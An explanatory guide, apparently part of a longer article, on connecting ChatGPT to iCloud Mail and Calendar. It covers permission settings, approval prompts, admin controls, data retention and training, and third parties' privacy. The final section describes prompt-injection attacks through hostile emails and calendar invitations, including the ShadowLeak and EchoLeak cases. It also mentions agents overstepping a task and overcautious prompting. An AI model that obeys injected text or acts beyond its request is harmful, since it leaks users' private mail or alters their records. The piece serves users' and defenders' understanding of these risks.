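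The same tool guards against conflicting edits with ETags, labels that the server assigns to each version of an event. Suppose Ines adds a note to the appointment on her phone just after ChatGPT has read it. The label changes, so the server can refuse ChatGPT's outdated version. Otherwise, that version could erase her note, because a program that updates an event through CalDAV normally sends back the whole event, not just the new time. A careless program could also lose the location or an alert this way. OpenAI does not say how its plugin handles these problems.

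If the appointment is in a shared calendar, the change will appear for everyone who uses that calendar. If Ines can only view the calendar, Apple's server should reject the change.

#### Preparing the reply

Ines asked for a draft, so ChatGPT should save one and leave the sending to her. If she had asked it to "confirm with the clinic", it could reasonably have taken that as a request to send the reply. ChatGPT can take the clinic's address from the email without looking it up. But if the clinic's booking system sent the email from an address that nobody reads, the reply will not reach the receptionist.

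ChatGPT should also send the reply last. If it sends the reply first and then fails to update the calendar, Ines will have agreed to Thursday while her calendar still shows Wednesday. She should also check the calendar herself, which takes a few seconds, rather than rely entirely on ChatGPT's report that everything worked. For plugins that carry out financial transactions, OpenAI warns that a message from ChatGPT does not prove that the provider completed the transaction, and the same caution makes sense for a calendar.

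Ines has already read the email, so she could do most of this more simply by telling ChatGPT to move Wednesday's dentist appointment to Thursday 10 December at 14:30. That avoids the first two steps and any errors in them. It also requires only the Calendar plugin, so she would not have to give ChatGPT access to her mail. The Mail plugin is more useful when she does not know where a message is or what it says.

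### How reliable the results are

Early reports on the iCloud plugins do not measure how often the plugins succeed. TechRadar's reviewer did send an email, but it was one message from a Gmail account. OpenAI warns that Outlook searches can be incomplete but does not say how often this happens.

A task like Ines's is harder than any of its parts because every step has to be right. If ChatGPT got each of the five steps right 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would complete the whole task correctly about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to about 77%. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates for ChatGPT. The real result could be better, because a model can notice that a search has found nothing useful and try again. It could also be worse, because some errors are hard to notice. For example, an event saved for the wrong Thursday looks correct until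 Ines compares it with the email.

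## When ChatGPT asks before it acts

A setting called an app permission controls when ChatGPT must ask the user before reading or changing anything in a connected account. By default, ChatGPT takes actions without asking if OpenAI considers them low-risk, and it may ask about riskier ones or refuse them. Users can choose a stricter permission, or sometimes a looser one.

### The four permissions

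OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four options:

- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change.
- Allow read actions: ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before it makes a change.
- Allow low-risk actions: ChatGPT reads and makes changes without asking if it rates the action as low-risk. It may ask about a higher-risk action or refuse it.
- Allow all actions: ChatGPT does anything the app supports without asking.

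"Allow low-risk actions" is the default unless a workspace, app or account setting overrides it. The help page dates from late August 2026, two months before the iCloud plugins came out, but OpenAI's page covering those plugins still listed the same four options and the same default in early December.

OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries "elevated risk". The option is not in the standard menus that set one permission for a whole ChatGPT account or workspace, but it may appear in the settings of a single app or connected account. OpenAI does not say whether the iCloud plugins offer it.

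To change the general permission, a user opens Settings, then Plugins, then Permissions. To change it for one connected account, they select the plugin, open the three-dot menu beside the account and choose "Settings". They can undo this later by selecting "Default" there. Since iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar are separate plugins, a user can have ChatGPT always ask about mail and leave the calendar on the default.

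Older guides may use different names for these options. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* dates the controls to June 2026, and a July version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* calls the options "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". These evidently match the current four in the same order. Most of the names now describe what ChatGPT may do without asking instead of what it asks about, so "Important actions" has become "Allow low-risk actions".

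### What counts as higher risk

OpenAI says an action may need extra review if it has effects in another service, could reveal sensitive information or is hard to reverse. Examples include sending anything to other people, such as emails, comments or invitations, making purchases, and disclosing private details such as health or financial data. OpenAI also lists changes to files, records, security settings and access permissions.

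Sending iCloud mail is clearly on this list, but calendar changes are harder to classify. Adding a guest to an event probably counts as higher risk because it usually sends that person an invitation. Moving a dental appointment that has no guests also edits a record, but it affects only the user, who can easily move it back. ChatGPT presumably makes some edits without asking, because if OpenAI treated every edit as higher risk, its default would hardly differ from "Allow read actions".

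ChatGPT may not judge the same action the same way every time. In *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it used their app, although the app could only read. Someone who appeared to be on OpenAI's staff replied that an AI model decides whether to ask based on the whole conversation, and that the model is "pretty intentionally cautious". OpenAI was still adjusting it at the time. The reply also explained that reading is not automatically exempt, because even a read request can leak data to the server that receives it. That risk is smaller with iCloud, since the search goes to Apple, which already holds the mail.

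ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without showing a prompt. OpenAI says this depends partly on where in ChatGPT the user makes the request. If ChatGPT refuses to send an email, the user can ask for a draft instead and send it from Apple's Mail app.

### The dental appointment under each setting

The table shows how the four permissions apply to Ines's request to move her check-up and draft a reply to the clinic. The last row shows what would happen if she also asked ChatGPT to send the reply. "Open" means the answer is unclear from OpenAI's documentation.

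| Step | Always ask | Allow read actions | Allow low-risk actions (default) | Allow all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the clinic's email | Asks | Does not ask | Open, probably does not ask | Does not ask |
| Read it | Asks | Does not ask | Open, probably does not ask | Does not ask |
| Find the event and check for a clash | Asks | Does not ask | Open, probably does not ask | Does not ask |
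| Move the event | Asks | Asks | Open | Does not ask |
| Save the reply as a draft | Asks | Open, probably asks | Open, probably does not ask | Does not ask |
| Send the reply | Asks | Asks | Open, probably asks but may refuse | Does not ask |

Most of the uncertainty is in the default column, which applies to most people. OpenAI gives examples of higher-risk actions but no list of low-risk ones. Reading an email is probably low-risk, though this one concerns a medical appointment. Saving a draft changes the mailbox, so ChatGPT should ask first under "Allow read actions". The default is less clear, because nobody else sees the draft and Ines can delete it. If ChatGPT only writes the reply in the conversation for her to copy, it doesn't touch iCloud and doesn't need to ask.

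Under "Always ask", Ines could see five prompts before she has a draft. OpenAI does not say whether one approval can cover several reads in a row, but the developer on the forum got a new prompt even when ChatGPT used the same tool twice in one conversation.

The last column applies only if the plugins offer "Allow all actions". Even with that setting, OpenAI's safety protections could still stop the email.

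### The approval card

When ChatGPT asks, it shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The buttons vary, but OpenAI lists four kinds:

| Button | What happens now | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Deny or Decline | ChatGPT does not carry out the action | The permission stays the same |
| Allow or Allow once | ChatGPT carries out the action | The permission stays the same |
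| Allow low-risk actions | ChatGPT carries out the action | ChatGPT stops asking about low-risk actions on that connected account |
| Always allow | ChatGPT carries out the action | ChatGPT stops asking about any supported action on that connected account |

The lower two buttons approve more than the action on the card. If Ines has chosen "Always ask" and presses "Allow low-risk actions" on a card for a mail search, she also lets ChatGPT make low-risk changes to her mailbox. To approve only future reading, she has to choose "Allow read actions" in the settings, because OpenAI lists no button for it.

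If Ines presses "Always allow" when ChatGPT wants to save a draft, the approval may also cover sending email later. OpenAI does not offer the button to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review, so it may never appear on a card for sending. But OpenAI does not make clear whether pressing it for a harmless action would also approve sending email later.

The card is useful only if it shows enough to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises ChatGPT Actions, an older way to link ChatGPT to outside services, for prompts with so little information that users are "essentially guessing". The card for sending mail seems better. TechRadar's reviewer, using an older plugin, could click "Details" to see the exact email before pressing "Allow". But someone in a hurry could skip that click and approve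 an email without reading it.

The recipient's address is the most important detail to check on a card for an email, because a mistake could send private information to a stranger. For a calendar change, the date, time and time zone matter most. In voice conversations, the user has to approve actions on the screen, where they can check these details.

When you refuse a request from ChatGPT, it helps to say why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that AI agents are designed to look for another way to do a task when a user denies a request. If Ines refuses to let ChatGPT move her check-up because the new date is wrong, she should tell it that, or it may try to create a new event on the same date.

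### Why a stricter permission leaves the access in place

Changing a permission affects only when ChatGPT asks. ChatGPT stays connected to iCloud, and Apple's servers have no information about its permission settings. Even under "Always ask", one tap on "Allow" lets ChatGPT read mail again. To end ChatGPT's access, the user has to disconnect the account and revoke the password.

A looser permission does not give ChatGPT new abilities either. "Allow all actions" would not let it edit a contact, because the plugins can only look contacts up.

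Permissions also do not limit ChatGPT to the task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. For example, ChatGPT might find that lunch with Marta overlaps with the new appointment and move the lunch too. Ines can reduce this risk by telling ChatGPT in her request to change nothing else.

### What administrators control

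In a workspace, an administrator's decisions come before a member's approval. OpenAI's current *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes four separate controls.

| Control | What it decides | Business | Enterprise and Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin installation | Whether members can install a plugin or get it automatically | Set for the whole workspace | Can also differ by role |
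| App access | Whether the plugin can connect to the outside account | On by default, set for the whole workspace | New apps generally off by default, can differ by role |
| Actions | Which read and write actions are available, if the app supports this control | Set for each app | Set for each app |
| Approval policy | When ChatGPT asks before an available action | Workspace default, with exceptions for single apps | Workspace default, with exceptions for single apps |

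A member may have the iCloud Mail plugin installed and still be unable to use it because the administrator has blocked the app inside it. If an administrator switches off sending, members cannot turn it back on through an approval card.

The iCloud plugins are more likely to work in a Business workspace than in an Enterprise or Edu one because of the default settings. For example, iCloud is not on SJSU's list of plugins for autumn 2026, though the list may be incomplete or older than the launch.

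Administrators can also choose in advance whether to enable all new actions that OpenAI adds to an app, only new read actions, or none. This would matter if OpenAI later let the Calendar plugin delete events, for instance. Some apps lack these controls, and OpenAI does not say whether the iCloud plugins have them.

#### Company email domains

An Enterprise organisation can ask OpenAI to stop people from connecting accounts with its verified email domain to a ChatGPT workspace outside the organisation. If Acme does this for acme.com, an employee can no longer connect their Acme Gmail account to their private ChatGPT, but existing connections continue to work.

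OpenAI lists 29 apps that support this restriction, including Gmail, Google Calendar and both Outlook apps, but not iCloud Mail or iCloud Calendar. This hardly matters for mail, because the plugin accepts only Apple's own domains, which no employer could verify. It could matter for calendars. Someone who opened their Apple Account with a work address, such as one at acme.com, enters that address in the Calendar plugin, and the restriction would not stop them from connecting the calendar to a private ChatGPT account.

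A separate setting, "Manage domains", limits which outside accounts members can connect inside the workspace. OpenAI provides it only for some apps and does not say whether iCloud is one of them. An organisation that wants to keep private iCloud accounts out of its workspace can disable the plugins.

### When nobody is watching

Approval is more awkward when ChatGPT works on its own, because the user may not be there to answer. OpenAI documents this best for scheduled tasks, which run at a set time or in response to an event. According to *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task that needs approval pauses until the user reviews it. If Ines scheduled a task to answer the clinic at 7:00 and did not look at ChatGPT until noon, the reply would wait five hours. If a user chose "Always ask", a task might stop before it has read any email.

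New iCloud mail cannot trigger a task, since OpenAI supports such triggers only for Gmail, Slack and GitHub. A scheduled task might still be able to check iCloud, but OpenAI's page does not list the iCloud plugins among the apps that scheduled tasks can use.

Dots have more freedom to act. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading connected apps with read-only tools. One early tester's dot noticed a missing invoice and prepared it unprompted, then sent it after the tester approved.

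That approval may not have been a fixed requirement. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also mentions "Custom Rules", which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. It is unclear how these rules combine with the four app permissions, or whether a dot can use the iCloud plugins at all. Until OpenAI explains this, it is safer to assume that a dot connected to iCloud may read the user's mail without asking.

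Workspace agents, which organisations can build and share for repeated tasks, follow different rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says that these agents always ask before write actions by default, but that the builder can sometimes switch this to "Never ask". The builder can also restrict particular actions, for example by allowing email only to addresses at one company. OpenAI advises against connecting a personal account that everyone who runs the agent would share, since colleagues could then act through it. A private iCloud mailbox would be a particularly bad account to share in this way.

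### Whether people read the prompts

Frequent prompts let users catch mistakes, such as the wrong date or the wrong person, before ChatGPT acts on them. This matters because a sent email is very hard to take back. With prompts, users can also reject some actions that a hostile email has tricked ChatGPT into proposing.

But people find it tiresome to approve the same harmless action repeatedly. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a June 2026 forum post, someone who used ChatGPT to maintain project lists in Notion complained about confirming every small update. They asked for narrower standing approvals, such as one for a single kind of action or for the next 30 minutes. "Allow low-risk actions" may help, but the permissions OpenAI describes do not include a time limit.

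A more serious objection is that people stop reading the prompts. The largest test comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which is about a coding agent made by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one ordinary permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

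Results may be better with email. The testers were working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and had less to lose than someone whose own mail is at stake. Computer commands are also harder to judge than a short message to a dentist. And Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was arguing for replacing prompts with its automated check. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with people tiring of the prompts.

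Smaller studies had similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain enough, with some reports involving both.

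Fewer prompts are not necessarily safer, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of existing permission systems, which found that a permission chosen in advance may not suit a later situation. Ines might allow all actions while she reorganises a busy week, forget that she did, and months later ask for something that should have led to a prompt. Automated review also makes mistakes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that it is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

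Prompts are probably most useful when they are rare and easy to understand. Anthropic's users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, since many of the individual requests were surely harmless and people may reject a plan because they want a different approach. But the gap shows that people will object to a proposal they can understand. An email with a visible recipient and text is closer to a plan than to a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when it cannot.

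"Allow read actions" seems the best compromise for most people who connect iCloud Mail. If Ines made four requests a day like the one about her check-up, and ChatGPT asked at every step, she would get 20 prompts a day under "Always ask", 12 of them for reading. "Allow read actions" would leave only the eight about changes. But it lets ChatGPT search her mailbox without asking, so someone with very sensitive mail may prefer the extra prompts or leave the Mail plugin uninstalled. The default is easier to justify for a private calendar, where most mistakes are easy to correct.

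## What happens to the email and calendar data

When ChatGPT reads an iCloud email, the text becomes part of the conversation, and OpenAI keeps it until the user deletes that conversation. On personal plans, OpenAI may also train its models on the text unless the user has turned this off. Details can pass into web searches or into Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to another. Disconnecting the plugin does not delete any of this.

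OpenAI has published almost nothing specific to iCloud data. Its general rules for connected apps presumably apply, but several allow exceptions for certain apps, and OpenAI does not say whether iCloud is one of them.

### From Apple's servers into the conversation

To find the email from Clínica Sol, ChatGPT has to send Apple some search terms. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that an app may also receive relevant parts of the conversation, existing memories, and technical details such as the user's IP address. A mail search needs very little of this information, but OpenAI does not list what it sends to Apple.

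Connecting the Mail plugin probably does not copy the whole mailbox to OpenAI. In its whitepaper, OpenAI says that ordinary apps fetch data when a request needs it and do not put it in long-term storage or a search index. Some workplace apps do index content in advance, but nothing suggests that the iCloud plugins do. The whitepaper predates the plugins, so it is good evidence of OpenAI's usual design but does not guarantee that the iCloud plugins follow it.

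OpenAI treats the emails that ChatGPT retrieves like anything else in the chat. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* says that app data used in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. OpenAI does not say whether it keeps everything a search returns or only what ChatGPT uses. The search for Clínica Sol, for example, also returned the opening words of an older reminder, which ChatGPT did not need.

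ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps to suggest prompts, so it may use their data before the user asks for anything. OpenAI does not say whether this includes iCloud. Users can turn suggested prompts off under Settings > Personalization > Suggested prompts, if the option appears.

In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators may be able to view conversations and logs of what ChatGPT requested from an app and what the app returned. Those records could include email from a private mailbox that someone connects in an employer's or university's workspace. Business administrators do not automatically get access to members' private conversations.

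Ines lives in Madrid, so her data also leaves the European Economic Area (EEA). OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names OpenAI Ireland as the company responsible for users there, but says processing takes place on servers outside the EEA, including in the United States. The policy counts data from connected services as user content, the same category as prompts and uploaded files.

### Memory

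According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Memory can draw on content from connected apps, "such as Gmail", depending on plan and region. After reading the clinic's email, ChatGPT might remember that Ines is a patient at Clínica Sol and mention it months later when she asks about dental insurance.

Some apps and sensitive sources prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories. OpenAI does not say whether iCloud is one of them. Ines can check what ChatGPT remembers about her by asking it or by reading the summary under Settings > Personalization > Memory, but the summary may leave things out. ChatGPT sometimes shows "Sources" below an answer, which can include an email that influenced the answer.

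Turning Memory off does not delete past chats. If Ines turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats that are still there. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source.

A temporary chat avoids most of this because it creates no memories and OpenAI does not train on it, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Ines would have to choose the personalised version before she starts, because the "Unpersonalized" one does not use plugins. OpenAI does not confirm that the iCloud plugins work in temporary chats. If she saves the chat, the rules for regular chats apply.

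### Web searches

ChatGPT can use information from an app when it searches the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it typically rewrites a request as one or more short queries and may send them to outside search providers. If Ines asks where to park for her check-up, ChatGPT might search for "parking near Clínica Sol Madrid".

OpenAI says it does not give these search providers the user's IP address or account information, though it may share a general location. For Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI says the search engine is Microsoft's Bing and the queries include no user, device or session IDs.

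This protects Ines well when the query is about parking, but less well when the query itself identifies someone. If a friend writes to her about a rare illness and she asks ChatGPT for specialists in the friend's village, a search provider might be able to guess who the patient is.

OpenAI says that some connected sources restrict web searches, but again doesn't say whether iCloud is one of them. It describes no setting specifically for keeping app data out of searches. Ines can tell ChatGPT not to search the web, but the model might not follow that instruction. Turning Memory off keeps remembered details out of later searches but does not affect an email already in the current chat.

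### Training

Whether OpenAI may train on information from apps depends on the plan:

- Free, Go, Plus and Pro: OpenAI may use it if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.
- Business, Enterprise and Edu: OpenAI does not use it by default.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro. It does not mention Go there, so Go users may want to check theirs. Users can turn the setting off in Settings, under Data controls, and the change applies on all their devices.

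It is best to opt out of training before connecting iCloud. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations will stay out of training after a user opts out. Deleting an old chat may not help, because OpenAI's deletion rules exempt data that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account. According to the Europe policy, this can happen when a user allows training.

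Even if Ines has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if she presses thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer in it. That presumably includes any email ChatGPT retrieved during the conversation, so it is safer for her not to rate answers about her mail.

OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. It does not say how well this works on emails, which are full of names, addresses and signatures.

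#### The exception for Google data

OpenAI has a stricter rule for data from Gmail, Google Calendar and other connected Google apps. It does not train its general models on data taken directly from these apps, even when "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and does not use that data to target ads. The rule does not cover text the user pastes in, conversations submitted as feedback, or information that ChatGPT includes in its answer.

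OpenAI has published no such promise for iCloud. It says that "some apps and connected sources" have extra restrictions on training, so iCloud could be covered by one that OpenAI hasn't published, but it is safer to assume that the general rule applies. The table compares the two for someone on a personal plan.

| Material | From Gmail | From iCloud Mail |
|---|---|---|
| The email ChatGPT retrieved, training setting on | Not used for training | May be used |
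| ChatGPT's answer about the email, training setting on | May be used | May be used |
| Either of these, training setting off | Not used, unless the user gives feedback | Not used, unless the user gives feedback |

The practical difference between the providers is limited, because a good summary contains the important parts of an email. If ChatGPT tells Ines that her check-up is now on Thursday at 14:30, that answer is eligible for training with either provider. The Google rule mainly protects what ChatGPT reads but does not repeat, such as the rest of a long message.

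The promise probably reflects Google's rules for outside developers, which restrict such uses. Apple is less able to impose similar terms because app-specific passwords work without its approval.

Apple's terms for its ChatGPT extension, a separate product, do not cover the iCloud plugins. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI must not train on extension requests made without a ChatGPT account, or store those requests unless the law requires it. Once the user signs in to ChatGPT, OpenAI's usual policies apply even in the extension.

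#### Advertising

ChatGPT shows ads to some people on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT chooses ads based partly on the current conversation, and can also use past chats and memories if personalisation is on. Advertisers do not see the conversations. OpenAI excludes Google data from this use but not iCloud data, so an email about a hotel booking could plausibly lead to a travel ad.

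Users can turn off ad personalisation under "Ad Controls", but the current chat still affects which ads they see. OpenAI says it does not place ads near sensitive topics such as personal health. The initial launch in the EEA and Switzerland did not include personalised ads.

### What remains after disconnecting

If Ines disconnects the Mail plugin, her old conversations still contain the mail that ChatGPT already fetched. OpenAI says that disconnecting also does not automatically delete saved files or memories. She has to remove each of them separately.

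| What remains | How to delete it | How long OpenAI may keep it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Regular and archived chats | Delete the chat (archiving only hides it) | Up to 30 days |
| Saved memories | Delete the memory in the Memory settings, and the chat it came from | Logs for up to 30 days |
| Information that ChatGPT remembers from past chats | Turn off "Reference chat history", where available | Up to 30 days |
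| The memory summary | Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | No separate period given |
| Files saved in Library or Space | Delete the file there | No separate period given for personal accounts |

For users in Europe, the privacy policy sets a general limit of 30 days after deletion, which should also cover the last two rows. Workspaces can have their own retention rules.

It makes sense to disconnect the plugin before deleting the chats and memories, so that ChatGPT cannot retrieve the same email again. The chats may be the hardest part, because OpenAI tells users to delete every conversation that used the app's data but does not mention a way to list them. Someone who expects to clean up later could keep all their iCloud requests in a few clearly named chats.

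OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows longer storage for security or legal reasons. This happened on a large scale in 2025, when a court order in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The order was temporary, but users could not avoid it by changing their settings. Such an order can cover any email except those ChatGPT never retrieved.

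### The people who wrote the emails

When Ines connects her mailbox, she gives ChatGPT access to messages from people who never agreed to it. Suppose Marta emails to cancel lunch because she is having surgery. If Ines asks ChatGPT to summarise her inbox, the news of Marta's surgery goes to OpenAI. Ines's settings then determine whether ChatGPT may remember it and whether OpenAI may train on it. Marta has no control over those settings and will probably never find out that her news was shared.

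Critics made this point about the Apple Messages plugin in August. Fortune (2026) noted that the person who installs the plugin has to approve the access, but the other people in the conversations don't have to. Fortune also quoted security expert Paul Walsh, who warned that the plugin could act like spyware against people who depend on private communication. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* added that one member of a group chat can expose the whole thread.

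Email threads have the same problem, since replies often quote earlier messages from people the user has never met. Many people choose Apple Messages because they consider it private, and few expect the same privacy from email. But the Messages plugin runs on the user's Mac by default, whereas iCloud mail goes to OpenAI's servers.

#### What data protection law requires

Regulators have written about AI agents in general, not these plugins, and mostly for organisations that deploy agents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, calls it "invisible processing" when an organisation handles people's information without their knowledge. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says organisations must be open even with people they have no direct relationship with. If an organisation gets people's information from someone else, it must tell them within a reasonable time.

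Read literally, the law would require OpenAI to write to Marta. That would be impractical and rather intrusive, and the law allows exceptions where informing people would take disproportionate effort. OpenAI might rely on one of these, but it does not discuss the question in its Europe policy. The policy links to an explanation for non-users whose details come from an uploaded phone address book, but has no equivalent for people whose emails ChatGPT retrieves.

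The ICO also says that organisations should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later. The Mail plugin only partly follows this principle. ChatGPT appears to fetch messages as it needs them, but the connection covers the entire mailbox.

Other European regulators have taken a similar position. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents in February 2026. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* quotes its warning that both "irrational rejection" and "uncritical acceptance" of such systems can do harm. The Dutch authority was more critical that month. *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, from the law firm Covington, reports that the Dutch authority warned of serious risks from highly autonomous agents with broad access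 and stressed that the organisations deploying them remain fully accountable.

Ines probably has no legal duties towards Marta here, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exempts purely personal and household activities. The exemption would not cover her if she used the plugin for a business, and it does not cover OpenAI.

OpenAI's legal position is also weaker for Marta's data than for Ines's. In its Europe policy, OpenAI justifies answering prompts mainly by its contract with the user, but Marta has no such contract. OpenAI presumably has to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, as it does for training. Marta could object to processing on that basis or ask OpenAI to delete her data, but she would first have to know that OpenAI had it, and OpenAI would have to find her email in someone else's chat.

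#### Is ChatGPT different from another mail program?

Any outside mail program also receives messages from people who never agreed to it. If Ines read her iCloud mail in Outlook, Marta would not be asked either. Nylas keeps recent iCloud mail on its own servers for the apps that use its service. Marta also cannot stop Ines from forwarding the email or reading it aloud to a friend.

This is a good answer to the complaint that OpenAI receives the email at all, because senders have never controlled which software the recipient uses, and email would hardly work if they did. It is less convincing about what ChatGPT may do with the email afterwards. A mail program mainly needs to store and display a message, whereas ChatGPT may also remember facts from it, put them into a web search or supply them for training. Some mail services analyse messages too, so the difference is one of degree, but Marta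 could reasonably accept that Ines uses Outlook and still object to OpenAI training on her medical news.

Ines can remove most of that difference. If she turns off training and Memory and deletes chats when she has finished with them, ChatGPT handles Marta's email much more like an ordinary online mail service. She can also ask for one particular message instead of a summary of the whole inbox, which keeps most other people's mail out of the conversation.

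## How a hostile email or invitation could misdirect ChatGPT

Anyone who knows Ines's email address can send her text that ChatGPT may later read. If that text contains instructions and ChatGPT follows them as though they came from her, the attack is called a prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests, its recent models resist nearly all such attempts. The few that succeed could make ChatGPT send private mail to a stranger or change her calendar while it appears to be doing what she asked.

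### Why a model can mistake an email for a request

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When Ines asks ChatGPT to summarise her inbox, the software puts OpenAI's instructions, her request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and an attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens".

The software can label who each piece of text came from, and OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. But the model still has to decide what to do with each sentence, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Ordinary email makes this harder because it is full of legitimate requests. Clínica Sol might ask Ines to confirm by Tuesday, and she might well want ChatGPT to do that for her.

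The slides compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects something like a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation between instructions and data.

Early prompt injections were often blunt commands. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the persuasion that fraudsters use on people. Such an injection may look like a routine message from a colleague and give a plausible reason for each request.

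A false message can also mislead ChatGPT without containing any instructions. If someone posing as Clínica Sol writes that the check-up is now on Friday, ChatGPT may move the event to the wrong day, a mistake Ines could have made herself. A prompt injection can even make ChatGPT do something unrelated to her request.

### Three conditions that make an attack dangerous

Willison (2026) uses the term "Lethal Trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, and the iCloud plugins can provide them.

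| Condition | iCloud Mail | iCloud Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Messages and contacts | Events and contacts |
| Untrusted text | Email from anyone | Invitations, and events that other people add to shared calendars |
| A way to send information out | Sending email | Possibly inviting guests or editing a shared calendar |

The Mail plugin meets all three conditions by itself. The Calendar plugin is less exposed, partly because most people receive far fewer invitations than emails. It is also unclear whether the plugin gives ChatGPT access to invitations the user has not yet accepted.

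ChatGPT's other features can provide a way to send private data out. For example, ChatGPT can use details from connected apps in web searches, and the user may have other plugins that can send messages. A hostile invitation could therefore lead to a leak through a different plugin in the same conversation.

The app-specific password's broad access matters less here, because injected text can cause harm only through the tools ChatGPT has. If Ines has installed only the Calendar plugin, a hostile invitation could not make ChatGPT search her iCloud mail, even though the password would very likely give access to it.

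Some attacks do harm without sending anything out. They might make ChatGPT move an appointment, hide a bank's warning in another folder or leave an important message out of a summary. These attacks are harder to notice if ChatGPT's final answer looks normal.

A hostile email can't affect ChatGPT until ChatGPT reads it, which will usually be when the user asks for something that involves the inbox. This would change if a dot could use the plugin to check mail in the background.

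### Reported cases

The best-documented case involves ChatGPT and Gmail. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware found that a single email could make ChatGPT's deep research feature collect personal details from a connected inbox and send them to an outside address. The user did not have to click on anything. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported that the researchers tested the method on their own mailbox and had no evidence that anyone had used it in an actual attack.

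Accounts of when OpenAI fixed the flaw differ slightly. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) says Radware reported it on 18 June and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Insurance Journal links the fix to 3 September. Both could be right if OpenAI fixed the flaw in August and told Radware in September.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* reports that the flaw also put other services at risk, including Outlook, Google Drive and Teams. It adds that the data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's own computer or network could not detect the theft. The iCloud plugins also send mail to OpenAI's servers, so their users would have the same difficulty detecting a theft.

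Radware researcher Zvika Babo then found a way around OpenAI's fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the new attack could expose data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Babo also showed that an attacker could keep receiving data from later conversations. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026.

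Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. The UT Austin slides cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that meant a single email could make Microsoft Copilot leak files. In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that a Google Calendar invitation could misdirect Gemini, Google's assistant, when the user asked about upcoming events. In one demonstration, Gemini operated devices in the user's home. Google had learned of the problem months earlier and said it had added defences.

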